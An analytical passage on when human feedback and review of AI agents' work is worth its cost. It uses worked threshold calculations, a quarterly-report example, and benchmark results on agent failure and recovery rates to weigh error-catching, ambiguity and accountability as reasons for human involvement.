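If feedback takes 20 minutes, combining the agent and expert is never the best choice. The agent alone is best for jobs worth less than about $109, and the expert alone is best for the rest. If feedback takes five minutes, the combination is best for jobs worth between $44 and $126. Yi and colleagues chart a middle range of jobs for which human help is best, but that range exists only if the help is quick enough relative to the benefit it adds.

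The formula assumes that a failure is worth nothing. If a failure also does damage $D$, feedback is worthwhile when $V + D$ exceeds the threshold. Suppose a correct quarterly report is worth $100, a wrong one does $400 of damage once the clients have it, and the manager's time costs $1 a minute. A two-minute question that raises the chance of a correct report from 70% to 90% has a threshold of $10, far below the $500 total of $V + D$. Spending 20 minutes reviewing every action is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than four percentage points. For a draft that nobody outside the company sees, errors do no such damage, so the same review would have to raise the chance by more than 20 points.

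Delay belongs in the calculation too. If the agent waits three hours for a one-minute answer, the minute may be the smaller cost.

### Collaboration first or fewer interventions

In a 2025 position paper, Zou and colleagues argue that developers should build systems in which people and agents work together before they pursue full autonomy. They give three reasons. Language models sometimes invent facts, which a person can catch. Instructions are often ambiguous, and a person can clarify them. When an agent causes harm, it is hard to say who is responsible unless a person took part in the decision. They illustrate the argument with examples from healthcare, finance and software but do not test it in an experiment.

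The argument about errors should weaken as models improve. Review raises the success rate by the agent's failure rate multiplied by the share of failures that a person helps it fix. On UpBench, Claude failed about 60% of jobs and recovered 23% of those it retried, so review would add about 14 percentage points if every failed job got a retry. If a newer agent failed only 10% of jobs and fixed half of those with help, review would add five points, and the break-even value for 20 minutes of expert time would rise from about $143 to $400. The falling number of interventions in Claude Code fits this pattern, although better models may not be the only cause.

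A more capable agent may also make better use of human help. Claude had both the highest success rate and the highest recovery rate on UpBench, and the weakest model in HAS-Bench gained nothing from help. The benefit of help could therefore rise as agents become able to use it, then fall as they need it less. The errors that capable agents still make may also be harder for people to notice, which would make review less useful even for serious errors.

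The argument about ambiguity is stronger. An agent that is skilled at building tables still can't know which quarter the manager means unless the files contain the answer. Li and colleagues' results suggest the same is true of choosing and shaping a research goal, and the 2026 models they tested could already do the rest of the work from start to finish.

Accountability is a weaker reason for constant involvement. A manager who approves the email without reading it is formally responsible but has not made the report safer. A company can also accept responsibility for what its agent does without having someone watch each step. It matters more that the responsible person makes the decisions with serious consequences and has the time and information to make them well.

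On these figures, as the agent improves, checking each table in the quarterly report would fairly soon stop being worth the manager's time. Taking two minutes to say which quarter the report covers would still be well worth it. Reading the email before it goes out would also remain worthwhile, for as long as the manager can spot a mistake that the agent has missed.
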